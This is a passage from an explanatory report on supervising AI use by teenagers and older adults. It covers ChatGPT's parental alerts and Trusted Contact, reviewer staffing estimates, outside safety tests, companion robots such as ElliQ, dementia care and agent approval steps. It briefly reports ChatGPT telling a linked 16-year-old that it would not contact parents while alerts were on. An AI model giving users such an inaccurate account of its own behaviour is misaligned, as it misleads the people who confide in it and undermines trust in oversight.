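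The study does not show that supervision is useless. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, told the New Mexico jury that teenagers who spent a lot of time on the platforms were more likely to have parents who were trying to supervise them. Heavy use may therefore lead parents to supervise. Suppose a mother finds her son online at two in the morning and sets a limit that cuts his use from six hours a day to five. In a survey, he will still look like a heavy user with a strict mother. Across many families, this could hide a real benefit of supervision.

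The finding is much better evidence against the idea that careless parenting causes heavy use. Lembke drew that conclusion herself, though New Mexico was paying her as an expert witness. Meta's general answer to such evidence, in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), is that plaintiffs' lawyers have cited its internal documents selectively. Publishing the whole study would let other researchers check whether that happened here.

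Project MYST covered scrolling, messages and videos, so its results may not apply to chatbots. A time limit that does little to reduce compulsive scrolling could still interrupt a long conversation in which a chatbot's safeguards are weakening. But a teenager can also have a dangerous conversation in ten minutes, which most time limits would allow.

The reported findings also do not compare restriction with conversation. A fair test would randomly assign families to use controls, have regular talks about AI using a short guide, or carry on as usual, and would compare harmful exchanges as well as hours of use. Until someone runs such a test, advice to combine controls and conversation rests on judgement. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media gave that advice in *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of its parental controls, in which the company also encouraged parents to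 talk with their teenagers about healthy use.

Talking to children about their chatbot use is especially sensible with ChatGPT. A linked account doesn't show parents the conversations, so asking is the main way for them to find out that a child has started confiding in a study tool. Parents have to rely more on restrictions for small children, who cannot be expected to remember a talk about chatbots when a toy says it loves them.

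### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

Three days after the launch, Engadget published the reactions of several child-safety experts. Torney welcomed some important commitments but wanted evidence that they worked. Josh Golin, director of the campaign group Fairplay, was more critical, objecting that nobody outside OpenAI could hold it to its promises and that its earlier restrictions on content about suicide, violence and drugs had failed or weakened during use. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law made a similar complaint about self-policing (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*).

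The experts agreed that linking was a weak point. Golin argued that most parents never use such tools, partly because companies deliberately make them hard to find. He would start every teenager on the most protective settings, including a time limit that a parent could change.

OpenAI says its protections already apply by default. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, told Engadget that teenagers do not need to create a new account or change anything. The company has begun publishing its models' results on tests designed for under-18s, covering areas such as self-harm and eating disorders. It confirmed that alerts go only to parents with linked accounts, and said it would keep testing and strengthening the protections with experts and families.

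OpenAI handles content well, since its teen protections apply without a parent's help if it identifies the user as a teenager. Its limits on when and how long teenagers use ChatGPT are weaker, because break reminders are easy to dismiss and quiet hours stay off until a parent links an account and sets them. OpenAI could block ChatGPT overnight for every account it classes as under 18, show crisis contacts to anyone who tries to use it then, and let a linked parent change the hours. Parents would then have a reason to link accounts, and teenagers whose parents never do would still have a limit at night.

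## Alerts to family members after review by company staff

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's still cannot read the teenager's conversations, so a safety notification may be the family's first sign of a crisis. OpenAI introduced these notifications in September 2025 and added Trusted Contact, a similar service for adults, in May 2026. Lawsuits accusing chatbots of contributing to self-harm increasingly concern adults, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*. In both systems, software looks for signs of danger, OpenAI's staff normally review what it flags, and a relative or friend gets a short message.

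### From a flagged conversation to a message

Suppose a man chooses his sister as his trusted contact. OpenAI set out the steps in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and on a help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*:

1. He enters her details in ChatGPT's settings, and she has a week to accept.
2. Later, OpenAI's monitoring software flags a conversation in which he may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger.
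3. ChatGPT warns him that OpenAI may notify his sister, and suggests ways to start a conversation with her himself.
4. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation, with a target of under one hour.
5. If the reviewers find a serious concern, OpenAI sends his sister a brief message with the general reason and a request to check in with him. She does not get a transcript.

The warning in the third step is honest, and it may prompt him to call his sister before a reviewer opens the chat. OpenAI promises that if he gets no warning, nobody will review the conversation or notify her.

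The system for linked teenagers differs in several ways:

| | Linked teenagers | Adults with a trusted contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the message | The linked parent | One adult whom the user chose |
| Concerns covered | Self-harm, disordered eating and some cases of violence | Suicide |
| Human review first | Yes for self-harm and disordered eating; violence may follow a different process | Yes |
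| Warning to the user | None in OpenAI's instructions for parents | Yes, before review |

The lack of a clear warning can mislead teenagers. In a September 2026 test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, using a linked account registered to a 16-year-old, ChatGPT replied that it would not contact parents, although notifications were on. A teenager who believed this and then learned that OpenAI had emailed a parent would have good reason not to confide in ChatGPT again.

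OpenAI widened its parental notifications twice in the summer of 2026. In July it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager for violent activity, though it does not intend the policy to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger (OpenAI). In the company's published sample, the parent receives an "important update" about the child's account and has to click for details, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. A busy parent could easily mistake that for routine account news. OpenAI is now gradually adding notifications for when serious concerns about violence lead to a temporary suspension or cause ChatGPT to end a conversation. These could reach a parent before the case is serious enough for a ban.

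OpenAI announced the second addition, disordered eating, on 18 August. The alerts went live only on 10 September, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI did not tell parents at the time. For just over three weeks, a parent who had read the announcement could have relied on alerts that were not yet active.

### Who is never covered

OpenAI sends no alert about a teenager whose account is not linked to a parent's, or about an adult who has not enrolled in Trusted Contact. Trusted Contact is unavailable in the shared workspaces that employers and universities provide, and neither system can help when someone uses a second account or a friend's. The link to a parent's account ends when the teenager turns 18, and after that the parent gets alerts only if their child chooses them as a trusted contact.

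OpenAI's list of concerns for parental notifications also omits psychosis. Testers using a linked 13-year-old's account described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, a pattern associated with psychosis. Trusted Contact covers only suicide, while China's duty to contact guardians also covers major financial losses.

### How many alerts would be right

A chatbot company has to infer danger from words, whereas a fall detector responds to a physical event. As with impairment, serious danger is rare enough that even good software will mostly flag people who are not in danger. Suppose a service covers 1,000,000 users in a week and 1,000 of them are in serious danger. Its software flags 90% of them and 1% of everybody else. Reviewers then keep 90% of the correct flags and reject 95% of the false ones.

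| Stage | In serious danger | Not in serious danger | Share in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Software flags the conversation | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Company sends an alert | 810 | about 500 | 62% |

The software produces about 11 false flags for every correct one, and human reviewers remove most of the false ones. They also discard 90 real cases, and the software misses another 100, so 190 people in serious danger get no alert.

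At ten minutes per flag, review takes 1,815 hours a week, which would occupy about 45 people working 40 hours each. To meet a one-hour target, the company would need at least 11 reviewers on duty around the clock, and more when flags arrive close together. If the service warned users before review, as Trusted Contact does, 10,890 people would see a warning, and only about one in eight warnings would lead to an alert.

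The company could cut this work by raising the threshold for a flag. If the stricter detector caught 60% of the people in danger and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, the same reviewers would need about 267 hours and would send 540 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. More than nine alerts in ten would be right, and parents would learn to trust them, but 460 of the 1,000 people in danger would get no alert. The company could make the stricter system look better by publishing only the share of its alerts that were correct.

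The invented rate of danger is close to a real figure. FeedBagel's *OpenAI launches 'Trusted Contact' safety feature for ChatGPT to alert loved ones* reports that, in OpenAI's data, about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed signs of a mental health emergency. But signs of an emergency are not the same as serious danger, and the other rates in the example are guesses.

Staffing may be one reason to keep alerts optional. If 2% of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 had linked accounts, the share Snap reported for its own tool, reviewing their flags at the example's rates would take about 90 full-time staff. Covering all 100 million would take more than 4,500. A team that large would be possible for a company of OpenAI's size, and better software would reduce the number needed.

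### How fast and how reliable real alerts are

The most detailed test of real alerts is the Youth AI Safety Institute's, from October 2026. The Institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it assesses but says it has full editorial independence (*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*). Its testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent's account and posed as one of four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but OpenAI sent no alerts.

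Longer testing on other accounts, over several weeks, produced four alerts. Two came before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, one of them three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two that came after the launch each arrived within an hour of the testing on that topic.

OpenAI disputed the results. A spokesperson said that most of the tests may have begun and ended before the parental controls were active, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. OpenAI told Tech Times UK (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026) that linking accounts can take several hours because the company checks the parent's identity. It said it has committed to notifying parents in under an hour once the accounts are linked.

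The Institute replied that it had linked some of the accounts more than three hours beforehand, which is roughly how long OpenAI says activation takes. The Institute did not say how many, so the number of real failures is uncertain. The wait is still a weakness, because a mother who becomes worried one evening and links the accounts may get no alerts that night. OpenAI added the three-hour wait to its help pages only after reviewing the Institute's draft.

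The system sent two alerts across 450 prompts, but the test cannot show that it performs as badly as that figure suggests. Psychiatrists judged that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline, which is a lower bar than the one for alerting a parent. The prompts also covered conditions for which OpenAI does not promise alerts, and one alert can reasonably cover a series of messages.

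The Institute concludes that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one message is. The results fit this explanation, but the accounts also differed in other ways. The new ones were on ChatGPT's free tier, while the two alerts after the launch came from paid testing, on an account that had probably been linked for much longer. A better test would link a batch of new accounts, spend several weeks discussing homework on half of them and distress on the other half, and then hold the same crisis conversation on all of them. If the Institute is right, OpenAI is most likely to miss a teenager who writes about suicide after only ever asking about homework.

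Critics of the original parental controls wrote to OpenAI that the most acute crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours, and that human connection during that time can prevent deaths (*Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage*). An alert within an hour leaves time to help, while one that takes three days probably comes too late. The alerts may have become faster since Common Sense Media's tests in 2025, which found delays of a day or more, but four messages are too few to be sure. The Institute found that some AI mental health apps for teenagers were even faster, phoning a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure, though it accepts that a product as large as ChatGPT may need to work differently.

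None of these tests measured false alarms. When OpenAI launched the notifications, it accepted that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, and argued that this was better than staying silent. Testers could check how often false alarms happen by using linked accounts to discuss sad song lyrics, a school essay on *Hamlet* or a friend's bereavement, and counting the alerts.

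Only OpenAI can supply most of the missing figures. In August, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how many families had linked accounts, how long notifications take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send one. In October the Institute said OpenAI had still not published safety data for individual features. OpenAI's first report on teenage use, published that month, put the average at under 15 minutes a day (Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026)), but 凤凰网's summary of the report includes no count of alerts. In its launch announcements, OpenAI described its reviewers as a small team but did not give a number. Without the number of flags and reviewers, outsiders cannot tell whether the one-hour target is realistic at busy times.

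### What a relative can do with an alert

The two emails that the Institute's testers received after the launch gave the type of concern but not the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether their child had written the message an hour or several days earlier. The Institute wants OpenAI to add the time and more detail about the conversation. More detail would reduce the teenager's privacy somewhat, but adding the time would barely affect it, and there seems to be no good reason to leave the time out.

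OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* gives sensible advice. It suggests talking calmly in private and asking directly about suicide. OpenAI says research has found that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. The contact can also offer to ring a helpline with the user. If the user does not answer, the contact should try another way to reach them or ask somebody else to check on them. If there may be immediate danger, the contact should call the emergency services. OpenAI also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe, although someone who missed an alert may still feel responsible.

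A relative who can't read the conversation may still misjudge the alert. A mother who sees her son laughing at dinner may decide that the alert was wrong. In the invented example, she would be right in about 38% of cases, and after one false alarm she may take the next alert less seriously. OpenAI could help by including in the alert how urgent the reviewers think the case is, which it could do without quoting the chat.

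The Institute's own staff received the alerts in its tests, so the tests cannot show what families do after an alert. OpenAI could find out by sending each recipient a short optional questionnaire a week later, asking whether they saw the alert in time, talked to the person and found help, and whether the alarm was false. Withholding alerts from a comparison group would be unethical, but OpenAI could randomly vary the wording and see which version led more parents to act.

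### When the relative is the danger

One of the teenagers the Institute invented was Amara, a 14-year-old whose mother had died and who lived with an abusive father. During the test, a message to ChatGPT said that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. If a girl like Amara had a linked account, a successful alert would go to her father.

OpenAI's identity checks can help establish that a man is a girl's father, but not that she is safe with him. Leaving the transcript out of the alert also gives her limited protection, since he can demand her phone and read the chat. If only one parent is linked, OpenAI has no second adult to contact instead.

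A reviewer who has read the conversation is well placed to notice when an alert might go to a violent parent, which is one of the best arguments for having a person in the process. But the reviewer also needs a way to act on that risk. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, when they link accounts, and let reviewers choose which adult to alert. Some teenagers would falsely accuse a strict parent to avoid an alert. Reviewers should probably still believe a specific claim of violence, because OpenAI cannot take back a message to a violent parent, but if it doesn't send one, it can still try to find the teenager other help.

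Adults have more control because they choose their contact and can remove that person at any time. But a controlling husband could insist that his wife choose him, and she could not add a friend as well because each account can have only one trusted contact.

### Users who hide their distress

People who know about the alerts may stop confiding in ChatGPT, disguise what they mean or move to another account. OpenAI then loses its chance to notify anyone, and the user may miss ChatGPT's advice to seek help. Some will try to take back what they have said. In the test about hearing voices, the tester later wrote that it had all been a joke and asked ChatGPT not to tell anyone. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but also recommended speaking to an adult. Under OpenAI's rules for under-18s, ChatGPT should not help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver.

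OpenAI could estimate how common concealment is from its own records. It could compare how often teenagers write about self-harm in the month before and the month after they link their accounts to a parent's, with teenagers who linked later as a control group. A sudden drop would suggest that some had started hiding such thoughts, though it could also mean that parents had noticed a problem and helped.

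It would be better to explain the alerts plainly to teenagers when the accounts are linked than to keep quiet about them. A teenager who knows that OpenAI alerts parents only to serious danger, and does not show them the chat, has less reason to hide things than one who thinks they can read everything. Keeping quiet would also reduce concealment for a while, but it would deceive the people the alerts are meant to help, and it would stop working once teenagers told each other about the alerts.

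### Family, crisis service or police

A relative is usually the best person to contact because relatives can sit with the user overnight, remove dangerous objects and go with them to a doctor. But a relative may be asleep or abroad, or may be the cause of the distress.

Crisis services have trained staff and can help users whose families are not safe, but the user normally has to make the call. For suicide and self-harm prompts that warranted a crisis resource, the Institute found that the share of ChatGPT replies naming a hotline fell from 88% before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens to 77% afterwards.

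The police can reach a home quickly and get in if nobody answers the door, but they can also frighten a person in crisis or make the situation worse. If the company in the invented example sent police instead of messages, officers would visit about 500 people a week who were in no serious danger. In 2025 OpenAI was still working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for instance if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

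Under Trusted Contact, OpenAI leaves it to the contact to call emergency services, although the reviewer knows more about what the user wrote. That is reasonable when the danger is uncertain. But if a user writes that he has already taken an overdose, waiting for his sister to see a text is hard to justify. The reviewer should call an ambulance, if OpenAI knows where he is, and then tell his sister.

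Alerts about threats against other people need a different order. Vidhya Ramalingam, who founded the violence-prevention organisation Moonshot, argues in OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that telling parents gives families a chance to step in early and seek help. That makes sense for a boy who has begun to admire attackers. But if he has a weapon and has named a school, OpenAI should call the police first, because his parents may hesitate to report their own son.

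## Family members and carers supervising AI for older adults

Relatives of an older adult with cognitive impairment often actively supervise the person's use of AI, rather than only waiting for alerts. A daughter may install an app for her father, read its answers before he acts on them and approve changes to its settings. Meng and colleagues examined this kind of supervision in a study of 45 people with cognitive impairment.

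### How the study worked

The researchers found participants through community health centres and hospitals, where doctors first checked each patient's diagnosis and ability to communicate. They interviewed 31 people directly, 22 with mild and nine with moderate impairment. For the other 14, including all 11 with severe impairment, they interviewed a doctor or relative who knew how the person used AI. The interviews lasted 35 to 55 minutes and covered which systems people used, what those systems required of them and who else became involved. About half of the 45 had used chatbots that answer medical questions, and 28 used apps for managing their health.

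From the transcripts, the researchers identified five ways in which these systems structured people's use of AI. Each had benefits, and each drew complaints:

| What the system did | Example | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Limited its answers | It listed possible causes of a man's dizziness and suggested contacting a doctor | One man wanted only a general idea, but it always told him to ask a doctor |
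| Brought in another person | It told a man to show its answer to his daughter | One man had to consult his family about things he could decide himself |
| Prompted the user to think | It helped a man find his medicine by asking whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before | One man was already tired, but the questions kept coming |
| Limited the relationship | It broke off long conversations and suggested doing something else | Some people found it inconvenient to turn to other people instead |
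| Disclosed risks and offered controls | It warned users that it was recording | One man did not understand what recording meant and felt uneasy |

Prompting people to think supports their own judgement. Meng and colleagues class the other four as protection, because they reduce risk by limiting what the AI does or what the user can do alone.

### Advice, forwarded data and a locked setting

The checks by another person ranged from a suggestion to a lock. In the daughter's case, the app told her father, who had mild impairment, not to decide by himself. He gave her his phone, and she read the answer and told him what to do. This worked because he followed the app's advice and she was there to help, but nothing would have stopped him from acting alone. She also went beyond checking the answer when she told him what to do, since she could have explained it and let him choose.

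Some health apps sent abnormal readings straight to carers. This protects users who forget a reading or do not understand it, so it suits people with severe impairment better than giving them advice. But the carer has to notice the message and understand the reading. Users who could have called the doctor themselves may also resent a relative doing it for them.

When a 60-year-old man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, the app applied the strictest check to this minor setting and refused the change until a second person passed face recognition. A face scan shows that a relative was present, but not that she thought about the change. If she is away for the week, the reminder goes off at the wrong time until she returns.

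The check would be better based on how much harm a mistake could do. Nobody needs to approve a new time for a reminder to drink water. Someone should approve a new time for a reminder to take a medicine with strict timing, but a pharmacist would be a better person to ask than most relatives.

### Why complaints fade as impairment grows

Almost everyone with mild impairment and many with moderate impairment described some conflict between safety and their independence. The man who had to consult his family said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." The man with the locked reminder said he wanted to chat with AI like anyone else, and that "this kind of care makes me suffocate". A woman with mild impairment complained that the measures turned tasks she could do herself into many steps involving other people.

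Accounts of people with severe impairment contained almost no such complaints. One carer said of a woman in this group, "She just does whatever she's told." The lack of complaints does not show that strict supervision suits this group, and Meng and colleagues warn against reading silence as consent. Some people may have lost the ability to notice a restriction, compare it with what they had before or object to it.

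The researchers also offer less troubling explanations. People with severe impairment used AI less often and for simpler tasks, so they met fewer restrictions. Relatives often pressed the buttons for them, and some doctors checked the AI's suggestions before passing them on. Expectations can also change. A man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry but was now "just right for me". His account is better evidence of acceptance than the carer's remark because he was describing his own experience.

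The warning matters when companies evaluate their products. If a product takes decisions away from people who can't complain, their carers may still report high satisfaction when the company asks them. Meng and colleagues recommend also measuring how often users start an interaction, understand the answer and challenge it.

The study cannot establish why the complaints faded, because the source of the accounts changed along with severity. Every account of severe impairment came from someone other than the patient. The researchers sensibly did not treat carers' guesses about a patient's feelings as evidence of those feelings, but this meant that a severely impaired person's frustration could appear in the study only if a carer saw it and mentioned it. The method may therefore explain some of the decline in complaints.

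The study has other limits. The researchers chose participants deliberately from particular clinics, relied on participants' memories and spoke to them at only one point in their illness. People with mild and severe impairment may also have used different products. A stronger study would follow the same people for several years, combining interviews with records of use and direct observation. Observers could note when someone pushed a device away or stopped responding to it, since people can do this long after they lose the ability to complain in words.

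Despite these limits, the study gives families good reason to discuss supervision early, while the older person can still say which checks they would accept. Meng and colleagues also suggest letting users mark decisions they consider themselves competent to make, and relaxing checks for those who consistently judge well when little is at stake.

### Fall detectors and medication reminders

Monitoring devices give a carer information without the older person having to ask for help. *Reimagining Resilience in Aging* reports that Amazon's home robot Astro combines fall detection, medication reminders and remote access for carers, and that Amazon sells it by invitation only for $1,599.99.

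As with chatbot alerts, false alarms from a fall detector can outnumber real ones. Suppose a woman falls twice a year and her detector catches both falls, but also gives a false alarm every two weeks. Her daughter gets 28 alarms a year, of which two are real. If the daughter lives nearby, she can check each time, but if she lives an hour away, she will probably start to phone first, and later to assume that nothing is wrong.

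This family would learn more from the number of false alarms per month in ordinary homes than from a laboratory accuracy figure. A two-way speaker would also help, since the daughter could talk to her mother before setting out. It would be less useful if the mother had dementia, because she might say she was fine after a fall.

Medication reminders have a different weakness, which is that they may not show a carer whether the person has taken the medicine. Two people with experience of dementia who advised on the feasibility study *From Checking to Sensemaking* (2025) said that carers often cannot tell whether someone has done a task without checking for themselves, even if the person has seen the reminder or marked the task as complete. The study looked at using generative AI to ask follow-up questions whose answers could help a carer decide whether to step in.

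The system might, for instance, ask what the person drank with the tablet, and a vague answer would be a reason to phone. But someone with poor memory may sincerely describe taking yesterday's tablet, so a confident answer proves little. A dispenser that records when someone opens it gives better evidence, though it can't show that the person swallowed anything. If a medicine is dangerous to miss or to take twice, someone still has to be there when the person takes it.

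### ElliQ and permission

ElliQ, a talking robot made by Intuition Robotics for older people who live alone, combines monitoring with companionship. It is about the size of a small table lamp and has a screen beside it. It starts conversations, gives reminders and asks how the user is feeling. It costs $60 a month after a $250 enrolment fee, but public agencies in several American states provide it free, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. In 2026 Washington became the first state to reimburse the full cost through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, with no cap on the number of suitable users in qualifying care programmes (Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*).

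Intuition Robotics gives ElliQ's users more authority than the app with the locked reminder gave its users. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's code of ethics. Two of the seven authors work for the company, so the paper is a better guide to what the company intends than to how well ElliQ works. A carer can suggest a goal, such as walking every day, but ElliQ promotes it only if the user agrees. Doctors whom the user has connected to ElliQ can set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions. The company promises to share data only with the user's explicit permission, and ElliQ cannot access financial data even if the user asks it to.

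Dor Skuler, chief executive of the company that makes the ElliQ robot, told AARP about a user who repeatedly said she felt unwell. ElliQ asked whether it could tell her contact person, and she went to hospital, where doctors treated a urinary infection that had developed into sepsis. Skuler said the robot does nothing without the user's permission.

The story ended well because she agreed. An infection can confuse an older person, so another user might have refused because of the illness that put her in danger. Companies can reduce this risk by asking for permission in advance, as OpenAI does with Trusted Contact. A user could decide while well that ElliQ should tell her sister if she reports feeling ill three times in a day, even if she objects at the time.

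ElliQ's newer features make consent more important. They include an app for carers, a continuous estimate of how well the user manages everyday tasks, and an alert that tells clinicians when an assessment seems advisable (Fierce Healthcare). These could help a son who lives far away, or reveal a decline that nobody visits often enough to notice. But Berlinger and colleagues distinguish companions from surveillance devices, and a companion that continuously scores its user is close to being both. They say that health monitoring requires the user's consent. For someone whose memory is failing, agreeing once during installation is not enough, and the company or agency should explain the monitoring again regularly.

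### Whether companion robots reduce loneliness

Supporters of ElliQ often cite a figure of about 95% for users who feel less lonely. In one survey by its maker, 95.9% of respondents reported this (Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In*). The company sent the survey to 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, and 173 completed it. About 166 people, or 60% of those who received the survey, therefore reported feeling less lonely. Some of the others may also have benefited, so the true share could be higher, but the survey left out anyone who had stopped using ElliQ in the first month.

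The figure has also been misreported. The Robot Report, covering a New York State programme that had given ElliQ to more than 800 people, wrote that it reduced loneliness "by 95%". A survey in which 95% of people feel somewhat less lonely does not show that loneliness fell by 95%.

None of these figures come with a comparison group, so they don't show how much of the effect came from ElliQ rather than from a friendly installer, a new routine or the end of a bad winter. Elizabeth Broadbent, who co-wrote an earlier study run mainly by the company, said the next step should be a randomised trial (Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*). In October 2026 the University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting people aged 65 and over to use ElliQ at home for about eight weeks, to learn what they find useful and what does not fit into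 their day (UTMB (2026)). This should give a fuller picture than a satisfaction survey.

Randomised trials of other products have had more modest results. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo either to use a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks or to carry on as usual. Among the 68 who finished, loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 points in the other, on a scale from 20 to 80. The difference of 3.1 points was statistically significant but smaller than the 7 points the researchers had treated as a meaningful difference when planning the trial.

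Trained human operators, rather than AI, wrote most of what the robot said in these conversations. They worked in shifts around the clock, reading what each participant had said and writing replies. The trial is therefore evidence for a service in which staff communicate through a robot, and does not show that an AI companion would do as well. It also excluded people with cognitive impairment.

Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, combined eight randomised trials with 611 participants. They found a small reduction in depression but no significant effect on loneliness. Only three of the trials measured loneliness, and their results varied so much that the true average effect could be anything from a large benefit to a large harm. Studies published since have had mixed results. *A scoping review of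 generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month controlled study of 60 people living alone, in which an AI care robot reduced loneliness. It also reports no statistically significant change among users of another robot, Hyodol.

There is less evidence on long-term use, but it is encouraging for people with impairments. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. All of them operated the robot in daily life, with occasional help from carers or the researchers, and four wanted to continue after the 18 months. Their scores on psychological scales did not consistently improve. A study of five women cannot show how many people would keep using such a robot, especially without researchers to help when it stopped working.

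A companion may be worth having simply because someone enjoys it. An agency that hopes to save carers' time needs different evidence, because these results concern how users felt. Carers could keep a diary of the hours they spend on visits, phone calls, false alarms and technical problems, before and after the device arrives. Somebody has to set it up, enter the appointments and find out why it has gone quiet. Earlier research suggests that this work tends to fall on the relative who already does the most, according to Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*

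### When the supervisor is missing or unsuitable

Lee and colleagues interviewed ten older adults who reported cognitive decline, each with one of their unpaid carers, three times, about a week apart. The participants had low incomes, and half of the pairs were friends or neighbours. Many of the older adults hid their needs from their children. An 86-year-old woman with a catheter needed help to dress every day, so she left her front door unlocked for a neighbour and hid this from her son.

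A monitoring app that reported to her son would have revealed this arrangement. An unlocked door is a real risk, and he might have found a safer solution, such as a key box. But she might also have stopped using the app or accepting the neighbour's help. She would probably have chosen someone on her own corridor as her supervisor, though companies often assume that an adult child is the natural choice.

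People who live alone may have nobody who can supervise the AI every day. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) criticises care systems that assume a relative is always available. It proposes a professional service as a fallback, and argues that AI should not make more of the important decisions just because there is no relative. If no one confirms that a man has eaten, the task should pass to a named service rather than disappear from a list.

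A busy carer needs the same fallback. If a daughter has not acknowledged an alarm within ten minutes, it should go to the next person, and she should be able to hand over her duties before a long flight. A distant carer can read data and make calls but needs someone nearby with a key. If two relatives receive every alert, one of them should be the first to respond.

Carers can also be mistaken. Five of the ten carers in the study by Lee and colleagues reported some cognitive decline of their own. The older person's account may be no more reliable. A man of 64 proudly showed the researchers his alarms and digital notes while his wife mouthed "no". She later told them that he often missed essential things, which she quietly took care of.

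Carers with a financial interest are the hardest to guard against, because they can use the same access to help the older person or to benefit themselves. One participant left cheques, personal details and cash on a table by the front door for neighbours who ran errands to the bank. This system depended entirely on trust, and AI could make it safer or more dangerous. Intuition Robotics keeps its companion robot away from financial data, which removes one opportunity for theft. But a son could still use his control of the settings to block calls from his sister, or ignore advice to pay for more care because he expects to inherit the money.

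The best protection is to divide power among more than one person. The person who manages the money should not be the only one who controls the AI's settings, and a second person should be able to see every change to them. The older adult also needs a way to reach someone outside the family, such as a nurse or an advocate, without going through the carer.

### One person's arrangement over time

Joan, an invented example, is 78, widowed and recently diagnosed with mild dementia. Her son Peter lives three hours away and will inherit her flat. Her neighbour Carol has a key, and her niece Alice visits every month. Joan has a fall detector, a pill dispenser with reminders, a chatbot and a companion robot.

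| Stage | Joan decides | Someone else confirms | First to get an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Which devices she has, who gets alerts, what she asks the chatbot and how she spends her day | Changes to her medicines | Carol |
| Moderate | When she gets up, whom she sees, what she talks about and when most reminders sound | Doses, health advice from the chatbot and changes to alerts | A paid carer by day and a monitoring service at night |
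| Severe | What she eats from the choices offered, what music she hears, who sits with her and whether the robot stays on | Anything a device recommends about her care | The carer on duty in her home |

At the mild stage, nobody reads Joan's conversations. A pharmacist confirms changes to her medicines, as one did before she had any AI. Joan chooses Carol to receive fall alerts because Carol can arrive in two minutes, and the monitoring service is next if Carol doesn't answer. Joan also writes down what she wants to happen later. Peter may then see whether she has taken her tablets but may not read her chats. Alice is to see every change he makes to the settings, and a solicitor, not Peter, will help with Joan's money.

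Two years later, Joan takes two doses in one morning. A nurse locks the dispenser so that it releases one dose at a time, and a paid carer starts checking the chatbot's health advice with her. Joan still controls when the lunch reminder sounds, because a mistake with doses is weak evidence that she can't decide when to eat. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* likewise ties a person's capacity to a particular decision at a particular time. Legal capacity also limits what Peter may decide for her.

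That winter, a chest infection leaves Joan badly confused. For ten days, the carer handles all her alerts and asks the chatbot questions for her. When these measures begin, the nurse sets a date to review them, and lifts them once Joan has recovered. Without that date, the family might well have kept them, since everything had been running smoothly.

By the severe stage, Joan needs someone in the home day and night. She can no longer interpret the chatbot's answers, so her carers use it only for suggestions, which they check with the nurse. Peter thinks the robot keeps her company and would like it on all day. One afternoon Joan turns her chair away from it, and she does the same the next day. The carer switches it off, writes down what happened and tries again a week later, at a different time of day. If Joan turns away again, the robot goes back to the agency.

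## Approving, stopping and remotely operating AI that acts in the home

If Joan also had an agent that could pay for groceries, answer her email or unlock her front door, other people would have less time to catch its mistakes. The usual safeguard is for the agent to ask before it acts. Robots can injure people directly, so they also need a way to stop safely.

### From a plan to an approval

Magentic-UI, a system for supervising agents that use a web browser, has a typical approval process. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe how someone could use it to buy museum tickets:

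1. The agent plans the task, and the user can edit the plan, for instance to choose the museum's own website over a reseller's.
2. The agent works in a browser that the user can watch and take over.
3. Before paying, or taking any other step it cannot reverse, the agent pauses and describes what it is about to do.
4. The user accepts or refuses.
5. When the agent has finished, it summarises what it did.

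The pause is most useful just before the agent commits the user to something. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a paper on shopping agents, divides a purchase into recommending a product, making a shortlist, filling a cart, going to checkout and buying. Only the last step spends money. An agent that pauses before that step can show the full price, including delivery, and needs to ask the user only once.

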